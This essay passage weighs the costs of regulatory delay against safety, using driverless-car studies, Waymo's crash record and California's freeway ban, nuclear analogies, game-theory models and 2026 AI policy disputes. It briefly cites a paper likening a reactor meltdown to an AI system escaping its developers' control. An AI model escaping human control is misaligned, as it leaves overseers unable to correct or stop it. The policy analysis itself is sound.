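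A random sample would be better evidence for either side. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) calls for representative samples in comparisons of how countries regulate. According to Fabry and Garbasso (2014), researchers have drawn 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 and scored how early and how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one. On average the two were very similar, although famous disputes such as the one over hormones in beef make Europe look more cautious. The scores don't show whether either was right to be that strict. Researchers could study the same 100 risks to find out what scientists now know about each, what the rules cost and what people used instead. That study would still miss products that nobody tried to develop because they expected a regulator to refuse them.

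## How far the evidence carries over to artificial intelligence

Among products that use artificial intelligence (AI), driverless cars are most like the power plants discussed in earlier sections. They replace human driving, which already kills people, and researchers can count the injuries from both. Nobody can yet make a similar comparison for the most capable general models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own.

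### Waiting for a near-perfect car

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The next year, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, used simulations to compare allowing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

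| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting costs about 520,000 lives. In none of the 500 scenarios did waiting save more lives over the long term.

If a car is safer than the person it replaces, every mile it drives reduces expected deaths. Waiting can save more lives only if the later cars spread or improve much faster. The first cars save few people directly. At the 2016 death toll, moving 1 per cent of driving to cars that are 10 per cent safer would prevent about 37 deaths a year. Most of the benefit comes from having many very safe cars sooner. In the early scenario, the cars improve by driving and are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, five years before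 the cars in the late scenario go on sale. This is Wildavsky's argument about learning by trial, which Kalra and Groves assume rather than test. RAND says the model doesn't predict how quickly cars will spread or improve, because users supply those figures.

Kalra doesn't want regulators to admit a car the moment it beats the average driver. A bad crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry, so she puts the right threshold somewhere between the two policies. There was also no accepted way to test whether a car had reached either one. (Kalra's spouse ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND says this had no influence on the work.)

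### What Waymo's cars have done since

Waymo's self-driving cars now have a long enough record to check the starting assumption. Waymo estimates that over 271 million miles its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

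An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on ordinary ones. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentage, but the error would have to be very large for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers.

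Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to show whether they prevent deaths as well as they prevent injuries. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's record also comes mostly from city streets, while its dispute with California is about freeways.

### California's freeway ban

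In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen had entered closed construction zones on freeways. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, reports that the company updated the software and paused freeway rides. After the rides resumed, Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

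On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. At the end of November the ban was still in force, and Waymo had no fix beyond keeping its cars off freeways.

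Whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes depends on how much freeway driving it shifts to human drivers. Suppose it shifts a million miles a month, an invented figure. At the rates above, that would lead to about three more injury crashes a month, though the true number is probably lower because freeways have fewer such crashes per mile than city streets. The ban also prevents about eight closed-lane incidents a month, so it would break even if three in eight of those would have hurt someone. None of the 11 incidents hurt anyone, which is consistent with a true injury rate of up to about one in four. On these numbers the ban is slightly too strict. If it shifts only 200,000 miles a month, however, the break-even rate falls to about one in 13, and the ban could easily be worthwhile. A car that drove into a road crew could also kill several workers at once, and those workers gain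 nothing from the ride.

California's ban looks proportionate in its design, even though the mileage is unknown. The state had tried a milder restriction after similar incidents in May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and the new one lasts only until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. City rides continue, so most of the measured benefit does too. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained staff, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) notes, so it can gather the experience it needs to get the ban lifted. The ban would become excessive if it outlasted a working fix, or if officials extended it to city streets on this evidence.

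### What each side takes from nuclear history

People debating general AI models often compare them to nuclear technology. At a 2025 summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance argued that too many rules could destroy the AI industry just as it is starting to grow. Cochrane made a similar argument about nuclear power. People who share that fear can point to the reactor rules that accumulated over decades, and to officials who were held responsible for accidents but never for smoke from coal plants.

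Researchers who want more oversight draw on a different part of the history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many are about weapons and treaties. Those on domestic safety rules discuss the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models for an AI regulator. One recommends requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds, which is roughly the burden of proof on a reactor builder.

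Hatz describes these works as quite optimistic about building on existing safety regulation. In Hatz's account, none of the writers asks whether the NRC's rules kept useful reactors from opening, which is a serious gap in a literature about learning from nuclear power. But the review included only works that recommended ways to govern AI or reduce its risks, so it may have excluded writers who think the main lesson is to regulate less.

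In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on Fukushima, where formal compliance let regulators and the plant's owner overlook uncomfortable facts. They want AI companies to document how they weigh risks so that outsiders can check. They compare a meltdown to an AI system escaping its developers' control, but concede that the sources and likelihood of such an escape can seem unclear.

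A third use of the analogy does not require approval in advance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would copy the Price-Anderson Act by making AI developers pay for a catastrophe, up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault, and requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and study the risks. Trout defends the cap, which keeps premiums affordable, partly because society stands to gain so much from AI. The scheme might catch dangers that a company prefers to ignore, without making every product wait for official approval. However, insurers would have to be able to price an event that has never happened, and the scheme does nothing about a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

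### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators measure radiation in sieverts and compare power sources by deaths per terawatt-hour, but AI has no equivalent measures. The European Union presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That figure measures how much computing went into the model, but it is a poor guide to the harm the model could do. As developers learn to get more from the same computing, a fixed threshold will also miss increasingly capable models.

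AI also changes quickly. Developers would release several generations of models in the 18 months that the president's order allows for a reactor review. Slow approval could therefore keep a product off the market until it was obsolete, and slow rule-making could produce rules for a danger that a different one had already replaced.

Much of what made reactor rules expensive has no close parallel in AI. A new requirement could force a reactor crew to tear out finished pipework, whereas a developer can often change software without rebuilding anything. Waymo finished updating how its cars respond to police directions before it filed the recall. But software changes don't always work. Federal investigators are asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company had installed its remedy. And if a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it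 work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. Hatz notes that this has no direct nuclear equivalent. Because copying is easy, rules for a few large companies also won't reach everyone who can use or modify a model.

The largest difference is in what people think could go wrong and what they expect to gain. Suppose that a year's delay in AI would cost a million lives through later medical advances, and that the worst accident would kill all eight billion people. The delay would then save lives on average if it cut the chance of that accident by more than 1 in 8,000. If the delay cost only 10,000 lives, a cut of 1 in 800,000 would be enough. Nobody can measure probabilities that small for AI, so someone who takes the danger seriously will find almost any delay worthwhile, and someone who dismisses it will find none worthwhile. (Those who treat extinction as ruin would refuse the calculation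 altogether.)

That calculation depends on how much the delay reduces the danger. A year's delay could reduce it a great deal if researchers learn to control the systems in that time, but could increase it if less careful developers catch up.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar argument against the fear of losing a race to China. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safety rules gains a lead of months at most. This is a good reply to the claim that deregulation brings a lasting advantage. But such rapid catching up also weakens the case for national rules, because a capability that one country holds back may soon appear in another. Abiri also argues that regulation often helps innovation, citing environmental standards that supposedly created the electric-car makers Tesla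 and BYD. Emission standards gave those companies a market, but a licensing requirement for AI models would not give AI developers one.

### A model in which oversight slows harmless work

Because the records are so thin, some researchers have used game theory to study how companies might respond to AI rules. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which government-licensed private regulators check AI companies racing for a prize. A company that skips precautions works *s* times as fast but has a probability *r* of a disaster, in which case it wins nothing. If a good regulator catches it, the company has to slow down.

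Leaving aside the direct cost of precautions, careless companies together earn (1 − *r*)*s* times what careful ones would. They are better off being careful when

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

If carelessness makes the companies one and a half times as fast (*s* = 1.5), both are better off being careful when the risk from carelessness is above 33 per cent. But each company also wants to beat its rival, so without oversight they tend to stay careless until the risk passes 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, oversight makes the companies better off by stopping a race that neither would choose. Below 33 per cent, it only slows them down, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation.

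A threshold of 33 per cent sounds reckless because the calculation counts only what the companies earn. If a disaster also caused other people harm equal to ten times the prize, the threshold would fall to about 3 per cent. The researchers accept that large harms to outsiders justify more oversight. They also point out that governments tend to learn how risky a technology is only once it is too established to change easily, so regulators would have to act without knowing *r* or *s*.

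The model is more useful on how to pay the regulators. Rewarding them only for catching unsafe companies fails if oversight works. Companies behave well when they face a good regulator, so the good regulator catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in better tests. Bova and colleagues would pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught. That keeps them alert, but it doesn't penalise them for slowing a harmless product, which is the same imbalance that critics see at the NRC.

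### A model in which a weak rule reduces safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how safety regulation can backfire when it applies only to companies that adapt a general model for a particular use, such as medical screening. Regulating these companies is appealing because a word processor doesn't need the same checks as a medical tool.

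In the simplest version of their model, one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of safety brings in $2 million, the companies split it evenly, and adding *x* units costs either company *x*² million dollars. Each adds half a unit, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the added revenue. The product then has one unit of safety, and each company makes $750,000.

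Then a regulator requires the adapter to reach at least 0.8, a level the product already exceeds. The builder can now add no safety of its own, knowing that the law will force the adapter to make up the difference. Doing so saves the builder $250,000 in costs and loses it only $200,000 in revenue, but the product becomes less safe.

| Minimum safety required | Final safety | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
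|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | $0.75m | $0.75m |
| Adapter 0.8 | 0.8 | $0.80m | $0.16m |
| Adapter 1.2 | 1.2 | $1.19m | $0 |
| Builder 0.55, adapter 1.1 | 1.1 | $0.80m | $0.80m |

A stricter rule on the adapter alone raises safety, but the adapter does nearly all the work and makes no profit. Rules on both companies raise safety and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. My numbers hold the revenue split fixed. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the split, and they find that weak rules on adapters backfire across a wide range of settings.

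The result depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. If they weren't, the builder would add none even without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rule and that an adapter can make up for whatever safety the builder left out. In practice an adapter may be unable to repair a dangerous model, so a downstream rule might keep a useful product off the market instead of making it worse. The companies' profits reflect neither that loss nor any harm to outsiders. The model therefore supports caution about where to place a rule, but a government can't use it to decide how strict the rule should be.

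### The policy disputes of late 2026

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has promised to make that wording more precise.

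This burden of proof is sensible for someone worried about overshoot. A company could release its product unless officials had evidence against it, and no agency could delay a model for years by asking more questions. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The Waymo case illustrates their concern. California also found an imminent hazard, but it could act without going to court first, and it had a series of public incidents to cite. With a new AI model, the developer holds most of the evidence, and the first clear incident might be the catastrophe. Requiring developers to share test results with the government would reduce their advantage in court without making every model wait for approval.

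The opposite approach is to ask a court to stop development. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Supporters can fairly ask why a company should keep building something its own chief executive calls a possible threat to everyone. Critics can answer that a warning isn't an estimate of risk, and that a halt would also prevent any good the models would have done. The halt would bind only five companies, so developers elsewhere could continue.

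On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had voluntarily put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

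People who want binding rules can take that as proof that one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals continue. Opponents can reply that the company chose to be careful without being forced. But the forecast measures only the delay, not the effect of the safety work that Amodei said the pause was for. If the benefits of AI also arrive about three days later, then at the invented rate of a million lives saved a year, roughly 8,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. The pause would make up for those deaths if six weeks of safety work cut the chance of AI killing everyone by about one in a million, but nobody has a way to check whether it will.
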